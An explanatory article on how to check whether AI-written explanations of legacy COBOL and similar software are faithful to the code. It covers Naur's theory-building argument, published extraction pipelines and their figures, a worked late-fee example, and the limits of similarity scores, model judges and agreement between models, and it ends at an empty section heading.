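# How to check AI-written explanations of legacy software

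## Legacy software and the AI explanations now written for it

A legacy system is old software that is still in use but that nobody now working on it fully understands. Banks, insurers, tax offices and hospitals wrote many of their central programs decades ago, in languages that few people learn today, and kept changing them as laws, products and hardware changed. Most of the original programmers have since left, and their documentation is often missing or no longer matches the code. In the last few years, organizations have started asking AI models for explanations of this code, meaning texts that describe what a program does, how it does it, or why. Models write these explanations quickly and fluently, but it is hard to check whether they are true of the program.

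### The systems and the people who left

COBOL, the best known of the old languages, dates from the late 1950s. Its designers wanted business programs to read somewhat like English. PL/I, an IBM language from the 1960s, runs alongside it on many mainframes, the large central computers that process transactions in bulk. Hospitals keep records in MUMPS, also from the 1960s. Scientists and engineers wrote in Fortran. Assembly language, in which programmers write out the processor's instructions nearly one by one, is the most laborious to read.

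OpenAI's October 2026 research post *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* says that COBOL is used in more than 40% of online banking systems, 80% of in-person credit card transactions and 95% of cash machine transactions. It also mentions Fortran's use in weather forecasting and in safety analysis for nuclear reactors. The COBOL percentages come from IBM, which sells mainframes, so they are best taken as a rough sign of scale.

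For its report *Information Technology* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, asked 24 agencies which old systems they most needed to modernize. It scored the 69 systems they named and picked out the 11 worst. These were between 23 and 60 years old, and eight used outdated programming languages. Both of the Treasury's systems on the list run on COBOL and assembly, and fewer people now have the skills to work with these languages. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernizing only three of the ten systems that GAO had singled out in 2019.

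Legacy software can be hard to rewrite even when it is fairly small. The US tax service processes individual taxpayers' accounts and generates refunds with the Individual Master File, which dates from 1970 and still uses assembly and COBOL, according to the Tax Policy Center. Federal News Network puts it at about 200,000 lines, which is small for such an important system, and reports that attempts to reproduce its logic in a newer language have been failing for a couple of decades. Agencies now hope that AI will help. An unnamed source in Insurance Journal's *The Race to Fix Aging Computer Systems Heats Up With AI’s Help* (2025) says the Social Security Administration plans to use AI in a three-year upgrade of its COBOL, at a cost of about $1 billion.

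The knowledge these organizations have lost is mostly of business rules, which are the conditions and calculations an organization wants applied, such as who qualifies for a refund and how large it is. Somebody once decided each rule, somebody else turned it into code, and later programmers who had never met either of them added exceptions. OpenAI notes that the code may now be the only place where an important rule survives.

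### Naur's argument

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought this loss involved more than missing documentation. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' minds, and that the program text and its documents are secondary. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person with a theory can do a thing well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

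Naur's main example concerns a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a machine. One group had written a good compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second group received the full annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design and personal advice from the first group. Even so, it several times proposed additions that bypassed facilities already built into the compiler, although the documentation discussed those facilities at length. The first group saw the mistake at once and could suggest a simple solution within the existing structure. Later programmers took over the new compiler without the first group's advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but the many patches had made it useless.

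Naur used this case and a second one, a factory monitoring system of about 200,000 lines, to describe what a programmer knows beyond the documents. The programmer can explain how each part of the program relates to the world, justify why each part is as it is, and see how best to change the program to meet a new demand. Naur thought nobody could write all of this down, because it depends on recognizing similarities between situations, and people can't reduce those similarities to criteria, just as they can't for faces or tunes.

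On Naur's account, a program "dies" when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the computer keeps running it and producing useful results. He called rebuilding the theory from the documentation alone "strictly impossible", but thought the need would rarely arise, since it was hardly conceivable that anyone would hand a dead program to people with no knowledge from the original team. For many legacy systems, this is now close to normal.

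The evidence for so strong a conclusion is thin. Naur's two cases, from his own experience or that of acquaintances, show that good documentation sometimes failed, but his claim that it must fail rests on the philosophical point about resemblance. Authors who work with AI have recently challenged that claim. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues that, contrary to Naur, the theory has to be kept mainly in the code, where others can inspect and execute it, because coding agents (AI models that write and run programs) retain nothing between sessions. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) defends prose instead, arguing that well-composed natural language can convey a program's theory very effectively.

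Both replies fit new software better than old. A team that has a theory can take care to put it into code or prose. The programmers who wrote a tax program in 1970 were not writing for a reader who would have nothing else. *Knowledge as Code* itself refers to the part of the theory that is in the code, so another part may be missing from it, including many of the reasons for the code. Naur also predicted, more modestly, that a revived theory may differ from the one the original programmers had, and so may contradict the program text. This prediction does not depend on the impossibility claim. An AI explanation of a legacy system is a revived theory of this kind, so it may contradict the code for the same reason.

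### How a pipeline documents old code

As of late 2026, OpenAI reports that its newest models are better at building and migrating software in COBOL, Fortran and Visual Basic. It tests them partly by having them move an existing COBOL program to another language. Models still have less code and documentation to learn from in these languages than in Python or JavaScript.

Engineers who want an explanation of a whole system usually build a pipeline, a fixed series of steps in which the model does only some of the work. In the first step, which needs no AI, a program called a parser uses the programming language's grammar to split the source code into parts and arrange them in a tree. The tree shows, for example, which calculation depends on which condition. Other conventional tools then use the tree to map control flow (the order in which pieces of code run and which ones call others), data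 flow (where each value comes from and where it ends up), and the files and databases that the program reads and changes.

COBOL programs are often longer than the maximum input a model accepts, and those programs have to be split up before a model can explain them. *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations* (2025) addresses this with a pipeline of two model-based agents, which explain single functions, whole files and the entire project. Their prompts include context from the rest of the project. *CoSTAR* (2026) argues that the smallest unit should be the COBOL section, a named group of statements that usually carries out one piece of business logic. But COBOL programs declare their data separately, in the data division, and those declarations can change what a section does. For example, a field with room for two digits cannot hold the value 100, even if the calculation looks sensible. A pipeline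 that extracts a section therefore has to include the relevant declarations.

The last step is to merge statements about code into statements about the business. "If field A exceeds field B, go to paragraph 310" has to become something like "reject a withdrawal larger than the balance". Some rules are written directly in the program's conditions. *AgentModernize* (2026) has its model infer the others from default values, error handling and dependencies between modules, then mark each rule as explicit or implicit and attach a confidence score. Merging saves the reader a great deal of work, but a mistake about one small unit can pass into the description of the file and then of the system, where it is much harder to trace.

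### Kalohia's pipeline

*Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements* (Kalohia, 2026) describes an industrial pipeline for COBOL and PL/I programs and publishes figures for it. The pipeline parses each program, maps its control and data flow, and gives the model structured facts about calls, database use and the movement of fields, rather than raw code alone. The model must answer in a fixed format, with fields such as purpose, inputs, rules and exceptions. The pipeline requests a program's summary and its list of rules separately. In informal trials without the parsing stage, the model invented more and covered the program's structure less well.

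After the model answers, ordinary software checks that the required fields are present and that every program, paragraph or data item named in the text exists in the parsed code. It also links each rule to the lines cited for it, so that an analyst can read them and accept or edit the rule. These links are the most useful feature for checking the text, but they are easy to overrate. If the text states that interest accrues daily but links to a paragraph that adds it monthly, the rule is false even though the paragraph exists and the link works. Kalohia concedes that "traceability alone cannot ensure correctness".

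Kalohia tried the pipeline on 3.4 million lines of code from a financial business. Specialists helped choose a sample of 158 of its 881 programs, and the reference set held 984 business rules. The headline result is 93% agreement with the experts' rules, but elsewhere the paper reports the 93% as precision, a different measure that gives the share of the tool's rules that the reviewers judged correct. Precision ignores rules that the tool failed to find. Kalohia lists missing rules among the typical failures but gives no figure for them.

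The paper also counts errors over the whole collection, for analysis by hand and with the tool:

| Type of code | Errors by hand | Errors with the tool | Hours by hand | Hours with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online COBOL | 2,230 | 2,398 | 5,440 | 1,630 |
| Batch COBOL | 1,789 | 1,935 | 3,520 | 1,100 |
| CICS (transaction programs) | 898 | 1,022 | 1,536 | 470 |
| JCL (job control) | 575 | 595 | 390 | 120 |

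The tool made about 8% more errors in total but took less than a third of the time, a trade many organizations would accept. Kalohia reports an average error rate of 0.25%, measured against lines of code. A reader would encounter errors more often than that, because the document contains far fewer statements than the program has lines. Kalohia does not define what counted as an error or say how serious the errors were. There is also a commercial interest, since Kalohia and Liubushak (2025) presented the approach in *COBOL Code Requirement Extraction with GenAI*, on the site of the software company EPAM, as a platform built on OpenAI's models.

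### What an error costs

The harm from a false statement depends on how the reader uses the explanation. A maintenance programmer reads it to find where to make a change. If it is wrong, the programmer loses a day or breaks something, but the old program still exists, and restoring it usually limits the damage.

When developers rewrite legacy software, they use the explanation as the plan for the new program. Kalohia's documents went to a product owner, the person who decides what a new system must do, for development on a different platform. If the explanation contains a false rule, developers build that rule into the new program. A missing rule may be worse, because nobody builds it and nothing in the plan shows that it is missing. The gap may go unnoticed until the old system is off and a customer with an unusual account complains.

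Auditors use these explanations to learn which rules a system applies, for instance to show a regulator that it treats customers lawfully. A false statement in one doesn't change the software, so no crash or wrong payment will expose it, and the organization certifies something untrue. Google Cloud's *Extract business rules*, the instructions for a commercial tool that writes such explanations, recommends using the extracted rules to find obsolete ones and as a "single source of truth" about the application. An organization that follows this advice may delete a rule that some customers still depend on, or trust the text over the code when the two disagree.

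### The missing reference

Programmers normally check whether software is correct by testing it, which means running it on a chosen input and comparing the output with the correct output. The source of the correct output is called an oracle, and it could be a worked example in a manual or an accountant with a calculator. A specification describes precisely what a program does or should do, and a good one can serve as an oracle for every input it covers.

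New software is ideally written to match a specification. With a legacy system, the specification is gone, and the organization wants the AI explanation to replace it. The central difficulty is that people ask for the explanation because no trusted description exists, so they have nothing reliable to compare it with. The program can still act as an oracle for its own behavior, since anyone with a working copy can run it and see what it does. But running it doesn't show what its developers intended, and a statement such as "the system rejects ineligible claims" has to become far more exact before any run could contradict it.

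Researchers who want to score these tools therefore need a substitute. Kalohia used experts' manual analysis, which is practical for a sample, but an organization with enough expert time to analyze every program this way would have little need for the tool. The experts also made mistakes, as the 5,492 errors in the manual analysis show. *LLM Vs Rule Based* tests COBRAIN, a tool that extracts business rules with a language model, against the output of COBREX, an older tool that finds them by fixed procedures. A genuine rule that COBRAIN finds but COBREX overlooked therefore counts as a mistake, and a rule that both tools overlook does not affect the score.

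## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

An organization that relies on an explanation needs to know whether it describes the program accurately, and agreement with experts or an older tool doesn't prove that it does. Researchers who study how AI models reach their decisions have faced a similar problem for years and have two useful terms for it.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separated two qualities that earlier work had often mixed up. An explanation of a model's decision is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached the decision. Either quality can occur without the other. For example, if developers add a component to justify each decision and train it on justifications that people wrote, it will learn to produce similar text, but nothing in the training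 ties that text to the real cause of the decision.

Jacovi and Goldberg thought it dangerous to confuse a convincing explanation with a faithful one. They imagined a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case, because it has legal consequences.

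An explanation of a program is faithful if it is true of the program and leaves out nothing that matters for the intended use. It is plausible if it seems logical and coherent to its readers. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, points out that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is correct.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that human judgments of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring its faithfulness. Anyone who needs the explanation doesn't understand the model well enough to tell whether it is faithful, so their ratings measure plausibility. This argument only partly applies to legacy software. A COBOL programmer who reads a clear explanation and finds it sensible has measured only its plausibility, but a program is much easier to inspect than a neural network. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*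 (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness in AI models as an open problem, because nobody can directly observe how a model makes a decision. Anyone with a COBOL program's source code can read its instructions and run them one at a time, so even a programmer who doesn't understand the whole system can compare one sentence of an explanation with the ten lines it describes.

They advised against scoring explanations with answers supplied by people, because those answers reflect what the model should do, and an explanation has to account for the model's mistakes as well. Almost the same warning applies to software, because old programs contain mistakes too and a faithful explanation includes them. Experts who write down the rules of a billing system know how billing ought to work, so they may record the sensible rule when the code contains a different one.

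### The program and the model that describes it

Whether an AI-written explanation is true of the program is a separate question from whether it reports how the model arrived at it. *State over Tokens* (2025) shows that a model's written reasoning can be a valid route to an answer without being the computation that the model performed. Researchers disagree about whether models can report on their own reasoning. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models lack access to the relevant information, while *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that their reports help to predict their behavior.

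Documentation needs to describe the code correctly, whether or not it also reports how the model reached its explanation. Suppose a model guesses that a late fee is 1.5% because that is a common rate, and the code happens to use 1.5%. The explanation is still true, and developers who rely on it will build the right fee. Now suppose a model accurately reports that it inferred a rule from a variable's name. If the name is misleading, the rule is false even though the model described its inference accurately.

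Nobody can check every sentence about a system with millions of lines of code, so a team could use a model's reports of which sentences it guessed to choose what to check first. Those reports would be evidence about the text's reliability, but whether each sentence was true would still depend on what the program does.

### The late-fee example

A short invented routine makes these distinctions concrete. It calculates the late fee on a customer's account:

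```cobol
01  BALANCE     PIC S9(7)V99.
01  DAYS-LATE   PIC 9(3).
01  REGION      PIC X.
01  FEE         PIC 9(3)V99.

    MOVE ZERO TO FEE
    IF DAYS-LATE > 30
        COMPUTE FEE = BALANCE * 0.015
    END-IF
    IF REGION = "K"
        MOVE ZERO TO FEE
    END-IF
```

The first four lines declare the data. After PIC, each 9 stands for a digit and each X for any character, and a number in parentheses repeats the symbol before it. V marks the decimal point, and S allows a minus sign. The balance can be negative and has seven digits before the decimal point and two after it. The fee has only three digits before the point and no sign. The remaining lines set the fee to zero, charge 1.5% of the balance if the account is more than 30 days overdue, and set the fee back to zero in region K.

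Suppose that an AI model explains the routine like this:

> Accounts 30 or more days overdue are charged a late fee of 1.5% of the balance, rounded to the nearest cent. Accounts in region K are exempt because state law forbids late fees.

It reads well, and a manager who knows billing would probably accept it. One way to test it is to predict fees from the text alone and compare them with the program's fees. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar procedure for AI models, called forward simulation, in which people try to predict a model's decision from the input and the explanation. For four accounts outside region K, the comparison looks like this:

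| Days overdue | Balance | Fee predicted from the text | Fee from the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,000.00 | 15.00 | 0.00 |
| 45 | 1,234.56 | 18.52 | 18.51 |
| 45 | 70,000.00 | 1,050.00 | 50.00 with IBM's compiler |
| 45 | −200.00 | unclear | 3.00 |

The first error is confusing "more than 30" with "30 or more". It affects accounts on only one day, but on that day it adds a whole fee that the program would not charge.

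In the second row, 1.5% of 1,234.56 is 18.5184, which rounds to 18.52. The program charges 18.51. Under the rules in IBM's *Enterprise COBOL for z/OS Language Reference* (2018), a calculation drops any decimal places that don't fit in the result, unless the programmer writes ROUNDED. HP documents the same rule for its compiler. Dropping the extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest cent changes the fee by one cent for half of all possible balances.

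This rule has an exception for floating-point arithmetic, which stores numbers in an approximate form and whose results IBM's compiler always rounds. In the bug report *result of a floating-point COMPUTE is truncated, not rounded*, the user peeterjoot multiplied 70.95 by a floating-point 0.10 with the GCC compiler and got 7.09, where IBM's rule gives 7.10. The exception doesn't apply to the late-fee routine, because its rate is written as an ordinary decimal. If the rate came from a floating-point field instead, the claim about rounding could be true on an IBM mainframe, even though the multiplication line would look much the same.

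### When the result does not fit

In the third row, the correct product is 1,050.00, but the fee field has room for only three digits before the decimal point. The routine has no ON SIZE ERROR phrase, which would tell the program what to do when a result doesn't fit. IBM's manual specifies that "truncation rules apply" in that case, so the program drops the first digit and charges the customer 50.00. Nixon (2005), in *Numeric field issue and mpz_add*, reported the same effect on an IBM mainframe, where adding 1 to 999.9 in a field with three whole-number digits gave 000.9.

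As a result, a customer who owes 66,666.66 pays a fee of 999.99, but one who owes a cent more pays no fee, because the fee comes to 1,000.00 and the program drops the leading 1 and stores only the zeros.

Other compilers may handle the same code differently. Klein (2006), in *what happens in case of overflow?*, quotes the COBOL standards on overflow. Under the 1985 standard, the program continued with undefined values. The 2002 standard lets each compiler's maker decide whether the program stops or continues with incorrect values. Klein was answering a programmer who had added 1 to a one-digit field containing 9. The OpenCOBOL compiler left the 9 in place, while an older Micro Focus compiler produced 0. The late-fee routine would charge nothing if the compiler kept the old value, because the fee starts at zero.

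Compaq documented that one of its COBOL compilers often kept the low-order digits while another did not. According to Veryant's *SIZE ERROR phrase and size error condition*, a program compiled with isCOBOL raises an exception, an error signal that can stop it. To work out the fee on a balance of 70,000.00, a reader therefore needs to know which compiler the organization uses, and sometimes which settings, as well as the source code.

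In the last row, the company owes the customer 200.00. The calculation gives −3.00, but the fee field is unsigned. HP and Fujitsu both document that an unsigned field keeps only the absolute value of a signed result, so the program charges 3.00. Someone predicting from the explanation might expect a credit of 3.00, or no fee at all. Another program may prevent accounts in credit from reaching this routine, but these lines don't guarantee it.

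The overflow and the charge on credit balances both look like bugs. The AI-written explanation describes a more sensible program than the real one, which makes it more plausible but less faithful.

### Kinds of claim

Someone who wants to check an explanation has to split it into claims, statements that can each be true or false separately. It helps to sort them by what they are about:

| Kind of claim | Subject | Example | Is it true? |
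|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | The program's parts and how they connect | The exemption comes after the fee calculation | Yes |
| Behavioral | What the program does in given circumstances | Accounts 30 or more days overdue pay a fee | Not on day 30 |
| Numerical | Exact amounts, rounding and limits | The program rounds the fee to the nearest cent | No |
| Environmental | The compiler, machine, data and other programs that the code depends on | A fee of 1,050.00 becomes 50.00 | With IBM's compiler, but not with every compiler |
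| Intent | Why the code is as it is, or what it was meant to do | Region K is exempt because of state law | The code can't settle it |

Structural claims can matter more than they seem to. If the exemption came before the calculation, the calculation would overwrite the zero, and overdue customers in region K would pay. But an explanation can also be wrong about the structure and right about every fee, because a routine that checked the region first and skipped the calculation for region K would charge the same fees. Jacovi and Goldberg found that some tests of AI explanations assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. That assumption is false for ordinary programs, so correct predictions support an explanation's behavioral claims much better than its structural ones.

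Numerical claims are a kind of behavioral claim, but they deserve separate attention because the evidence for them is often in the data declarations, which may be thousands of lines away from the calculation.

Environmental claims depend on things outside the source code. For example, the days field only goes up to 999, so the program that fills it determines what happens to a debt 1,000 days old.

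The late-fee text makes a true claim about behavior and a claim about intent in the same sentence. A reader who confirms from the code that region K is exempt may feel that the whole sentence has been checked. But the company could have exempted region K because of a law, a court settlement, a marketing promise or a pilot project that someone forgot to end, and the code would be the same in each case. Even a statute that forbids late fees there would not show that it was the reason for the exemption. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) similarly argues that a model that gives coherent reasons for a person's decision may not have identified what led to it. People can also give convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes someone has secretly manipulated.

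### Soundness and completeness

An explanation can fail by containing something false or by leaving so much open that it hardly describes the program. To borrow two terms from logic, an explanation is sound if the program never does anything the explanation rules out, and complete if the explanation rules out everything the program never does.

Let *P* be the set of account and fee pairs that the program can produce, and let *T* be the set of pairs that are consistent with the text. The text is sound if *P* ⊆ *T*, meaning that every pair in *P* is also in *T*. It is complete if *T* ⊆ *P*. If both hold, the sets are identical, and a reader could work out the fee on any account from the text alone.

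"The routine returns a number" is sound because the program always returns a number, so it never does anything the sentence rules out. But the sentence is almost useless, because the fee field can hold 100,000 different values, from 0.00 to 999.99, and the sentence is consistent with all of them for any given account, while the program produces only one.

A slightly better text would be "Only accounts more than 30 days overdue pay a late fee, and accounts in region K never do." This is also sound, and it rules out many possible behaviors, but a reader still can't work out how much anyone pays. The original AI text gives an amount, which is more useful but also more likely to be wrong. A writer can always reduce the risk of error by being vaguer, and any score that counts only false statements, such as Kalohia's precision figure, will reward this.

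Completeness alone is no better. "The fee is always above 10.00 and always below 5.00" contradicts itself, yet it is complete by the definition because it rules out every fee, including all the ones that the program never charges.

A specific false claim, such as one wrong number, usually breaks both conditions. For the account with a balance of 1,000.00 on day 30, the program charges nothing. The AI text rules this out, so the text is unsound. The text also allows a fee of 15.00, which the program never charges on that account, so it is incomplete as well.

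Jacovi and Goldberg argued that every explanation of a model is an approximation that loses information, so it must depart from the model's real reasoning on some inputs. Applying this argument to software conflates omission with falsehood, which are separate under the definitions. A short text about a long program usually has to leave something out, but it can leave some cases open without saying anything false.

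The definitions apply most directly to claims about behavior. To cover structural claims, *P* has to include the steps the program takes as well as its fees. The definitions do not cover claims about intent at all. If someone deletes "because state law forbids late fees" from the AI text, the text still rules out exactly the same fees. An explanation could therefore be sound and complete about everything the program does and still give a false reason for it.

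### Completeness for a particular use

Here is a version that is sound and complete about the fee, assuming a compiler that handles overflow as IBM's does:

> If an account is more than 30 days overdue and is not in region K, the program sets the fee to 1.5% of the balance, ignoring any minus sign and dropping fractions of a cent. If the result is 1,000.00 or more, the program keeps only the last three digits before the decimal point, and the cents. For all other accounts, the fee is zero.

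This is about as long as the code. An equally complete text about a million-line system would be too long for anyone to want, so an explanation has to leave things out, and which omissions are tolerable depends on the reader. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* notes that work on interpretable AI has long judged explanations relative to the task they serve. An explanation of software is complete enough for a particular use if it settles every point where a wrong guess would matter to that use.

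A call-center employee who has to tell customers why they were charged a fee needs only a short explanation, such as "Accounts more than 30 days overdue pay about 1.5%, except in region K." This is enough as long as no customer owes more than a few thousand and none is in credit. The word "about" keeps the sentence true even though the program drops fractions of a cent, and the employee doesn't need more precision.

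Developers who are rewriting the program need much more. If they round to the nearest cent, about half of their fees will be one cent too high, which comes to roughly 5,000.00 on a million fees. They also have to decide whether to reproduce or correct the overflow and the charge on credit balances, which they can't do unless they know about both. An auditor may care much more about the company charging late fees to people it owes money than about the one-cent differences.

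Jacovi and Goldberg reached a similar position on AI models. They considered perfect faithfulness a "unicorn" and asked for ways to say when an explanation is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful in practice. One of their suggestions was to grade faithfulness separately for different regions of the input. The late-fee text would score well for accounts less than 30 days overdue and for all of region K, but badly on day 30 and for very large balances.

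A single percentage over all accounts would hide this pattern and depend heavily on who the customers are. If nine in ten accounts are up to date, the explanation "nobody pays a late fee" is right for at least 90% of accounts.

An explanation's use determines what it may leave out, but doesn't excuse false statements, even ones that help users. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they trust the right answers more and perform better, although the highlights never show what the model relied on. The late-fee text could help a call center in the same way. Customers who hear that state law forbids late fees in region K might well stop asking why their neighbors don't pay them, and complaints would close faster whether or not such a law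 exists.

People may also use an explanation later for something other than its original purpose. A summary that a company commissioned for its call center may be the only description available when developers begin a rewrite three years later, and they will have no way of knowing that its author left out the overflow because no customer then owed more than 66,666.66.

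## Text scores, model judges and agreement between models

Without running the program, a team can measure how closely an explanation resembles a comment that a programmer once wrote, ask another AI model to grade it, or have several models explain the same code and see whether they agree. These are the easiest checks to run, and a team could apply them to every explanation of a system with millions of lines of code. It is much less clear whether they measure faithfulness or only plausibility.

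### Comparing explanations with programmers' comments

Diggs, Doyle and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for Legacy Code Modernization*, looked for an automatic score that could replace expert reviewers. They used part of a US veterans' health records system written in MUMPS and a Walmart file manager written in IBM mainframe assembly. They replaced the programmers' comments with placeholders and had four models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, write a comment for each placeholder. Nine specialists rated a sample of the models' comments and the original ones for truth, completeness, readability and usefulness.

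The models are now several generations old, so the ratings are mainly of historical interest. On MUMPS, GPT-4 Turbo's comments averaged 9.1 out of 10 for truth, and all four models wrote more readable comments than the programmers. On assembly, Llama 3's comments averaged 6.5 for truth and the programmers' own only 7.3. But the assembly specialists hardly agreed with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between 0.12 and 0.22, compared with 0.65 to 0.89 for MUMPS.

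Diggs and colleagues compared these ratings with measures of the code's complexity, the cost of generating the comments, and the comments' readability and similarity to the originals. No measure in their tables had a correlation above 0.34 with any of the ratings, which accounts for only about 12% of the variation. For assembly, the experts disagreed so much that even an excellent measure might have correlated weakly with their ratings. Disagreement doesn't explain the weak results for MUMPS, where the best correlation with the ratings for truth was only 0.19.

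The late-fee routine shows how a similarity score can go wrong. Suppose a programmer's comment reads "Accounts more than 30 days overdue are charged a late fee of 1.5% of the balance." The AI text begins "Accounts 30 or more days overdue are charged a late fee of 1.5% of the balance", which shares 15 of its 16 words with the comment but is wrong about day 30. "Customers owe nothing extra until day 31, then 1.5 cents per dollar outstanding" makes the same claim as the comment but shares no words with it. More advanced scores also compare meanings, but they still need a trusted comment, and legacy systems often have none.

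### What a judge's score means

A model judge is an AI model that grades text from other models. *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations* used GPT-4o to judge explanations of single COBOL functions. The judge compared the output of the paper's two-agent pipeline with that of a model given less context, using the original programmers' comments as a benchmark. The explanations weren't labelled by system. The pipeline's explanations averaged 6.01 out of 10, and the other model's averaged 5.57.

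This difference of 0.44 is hard to interpret because the judge combined clarity, conciseness and correctness in one score. The average would rise by 0.44 if every explanation became slightly clearer, or if one in ten stopped being false and gained 4.4 points. A team rewriting a payroll system would care far more about the second improvement.

Two of the paper's authors also checked 54 of the pipeline's explanations by hand and gave them an average of 0.995 out of 1 for avoiding invented content. If almost nothing in them was false, a judge that gave such explanations about 6 out of 10 must have been grading mostly style or completeness. The paper reports no such check for the other explanations, so those may have contained more errors.

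The functions were also unusually well documented. The authors kept only 243 functions whose comments they both considered correct. Half of these comments had ten words or fewer, while the pipeline aimed for explanations of up to 75 words, so most claims in an explanation had no counterpart in the comment.

For one whole project, a health application, the judge ranked the broad, abstract original description above the AI-written one. The authors preferred the AI-written description, which mentioned specific data such as blood pressure and heart rate. They suspected that the judge was biased toward abstract descriptions. Such a bias would reward explanations so vague that they are unlikely to be wrong but are also useless.

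### Colombo's confidence score

If the code has no comments to compare a summary with, a team can compare summaries from different models. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (Colombo, Tokkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for COBOL that the outsourcing company Infosys has put into use. Llama 3.3, Grok 3 and Infosys's own tool, which uses an OpenAI model, each summarize the same piece of code. An OpenAI model then compares the Llama and Grok summaries separately with Infosys's. For each comparison, it lists contradictions and missing details, chooses "Agree", "Mostly Agree" or "Disagree", and gives a score from 0 to 10. Its instructions are to ignore differences in wording and reserve "Disagree" for contradictions or omissions that would change the program's behavior.

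The method averages the two scores, but counts a score as zero if its label is "Disagree". A 10 with "Agree" and a 5 with "Disagree" therefore give 5, the same as two 5s with "Mostly Agree". A reviewer can't tell from the average alone whether the judge found a serious conflict, but could still check the list of contradictions.

If the judge disagrees both times, the method also subtracts a penalty. For a score *s*, the strength of the disagreement is (5 − *s*)/5, which ranges from 0 for a score of 5 to 1 for a score of 0. The penalty is the average strength multiplied by a maximum, which is 3.5 in the paper's examples. The method then replaces any negative result with zero. The penalty can never change the result, because two "Disagree" labels already make the average from which it is subtracted zero. In the paper's examples, scores of 3 and 2 give a penalty of 1.75 and two 5s give none,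 and both cases end at 0.

The next ingredient is perplexity, which measures how predictable a model found its own words. If the model gave the *n* tokens (words or parts of words) of a summary the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ)/*n*)

Perplexity is 1 when a model is completely certain of every token and 2 when it gives every token a probability of one half. The method converts a perplexity of 1.2 or less into a confidence of 10 and a perplexity of 8.5 or more into 0, and scales values in between linearly. It then takes a weighted average in which agreement counts for 60% to 80%.

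Predictable wording isn't necessarily true. "Rounded to the nearest cent" is a common phrase, but the late-fee routine doesn't do this. The statement that a fee of 1,050.00 becomes 50.00 is true but odd, so a model would probably assign it a lower probability. Colombo and colleagues saw a similar problem when two largely accurate summaries received low confidence because they contained specialized mainframe terms.

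The final step is the only one that checks the summary against the code. A model reads both and rates from 1 to 5 how much of the important logic the summary covers. It does this three times, and the method doubles the average to get a coverage score of up to 10. The method then multiplies the confidence so far by the coverage score divided by 10, so a confidence of 8.5 with a coverage of 4 becomes 3.4.

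### Testing the confidence score

Colombo and colleagues tried the method on CardDemo, a credit card application that Amazon publishes as an example for mainframe migration. Specialists with at least 15 years of experience decided whether each summary was acceptable for use. The paper describes a test on 100 pieces of code, but its results add up to 30:

| Confidence | Summaries | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
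| 7 or more | 17 | 16 |
| 4 to just under 7 | 10 | 6 |
| Under 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 22 |

The paper does not explain what happened to the other 70. A bigger problem is that all the summaries came from one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and confidence was calculated from perplexity and coverage alone, so the test provides no evidence about agreement between models, which is the method's main idea.

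Some of the published scores also don't match the formula. One summary had a perplexity of 7.8 and a coverage of 7.0, which should give a confidence of about 0.7, but the paper reports 5.5. Five summaries had a perplexity above 6, so all five should have a confidence below 4, but the table lists only three in that range.

Even if the table is right, 17 summaries are too few to establish a low error rate. With 16 of the 17 acceptable, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of acceptable summaries is about 71% to nearly 100%. Colombo and colleagues suggest that organizations could use the high-confidence summaries without expert review. If the true share were near the bottom of the interval, more than a quarter of those summaries would be unacceptable.

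### The argument from agreement

People compare models on the assumption that a description of the code is probably true if several models agree on it. That inference depends on several premises.

The models have to interpret the code reasonably accurately, or they could all agree on a misreading. The judge has to recognize real agreement, and one that ignores wording might miss the difference between "more than 30 days" and "30 or more". The summaries have to cover everything that matters. If none of them mentions that large fees overflow, they can agree perfectly and still leave a developer with the wrong plan.

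Above all, the models must rarely make the same mistake. Suppose that two judges check whether a claim is true, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If each judge has an error rate of *p* and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both are wrong is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%.

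| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85.5% |
| One right, one wrong | 18% | 9% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 5.5% |
| Chance of error when they agree | 1.2% | 6% |

If the judges' errors are independent, agreement between them reduces the chance of a mistake from 10% to 1.2%. If their errors are correlated, the chance falls only to 6%, although the judges agree more often and so look more convincing.

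This calculation is for yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers are always the same. Two models that summarize code can misread it in different ways, and the judge may then detect the disagreement. But some mistakes about the late-fee routine are much more likely than others. Several models could easily report that it rounds to the nearest cent, because a reader would expect that of a billing program.

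### Shared mistakes

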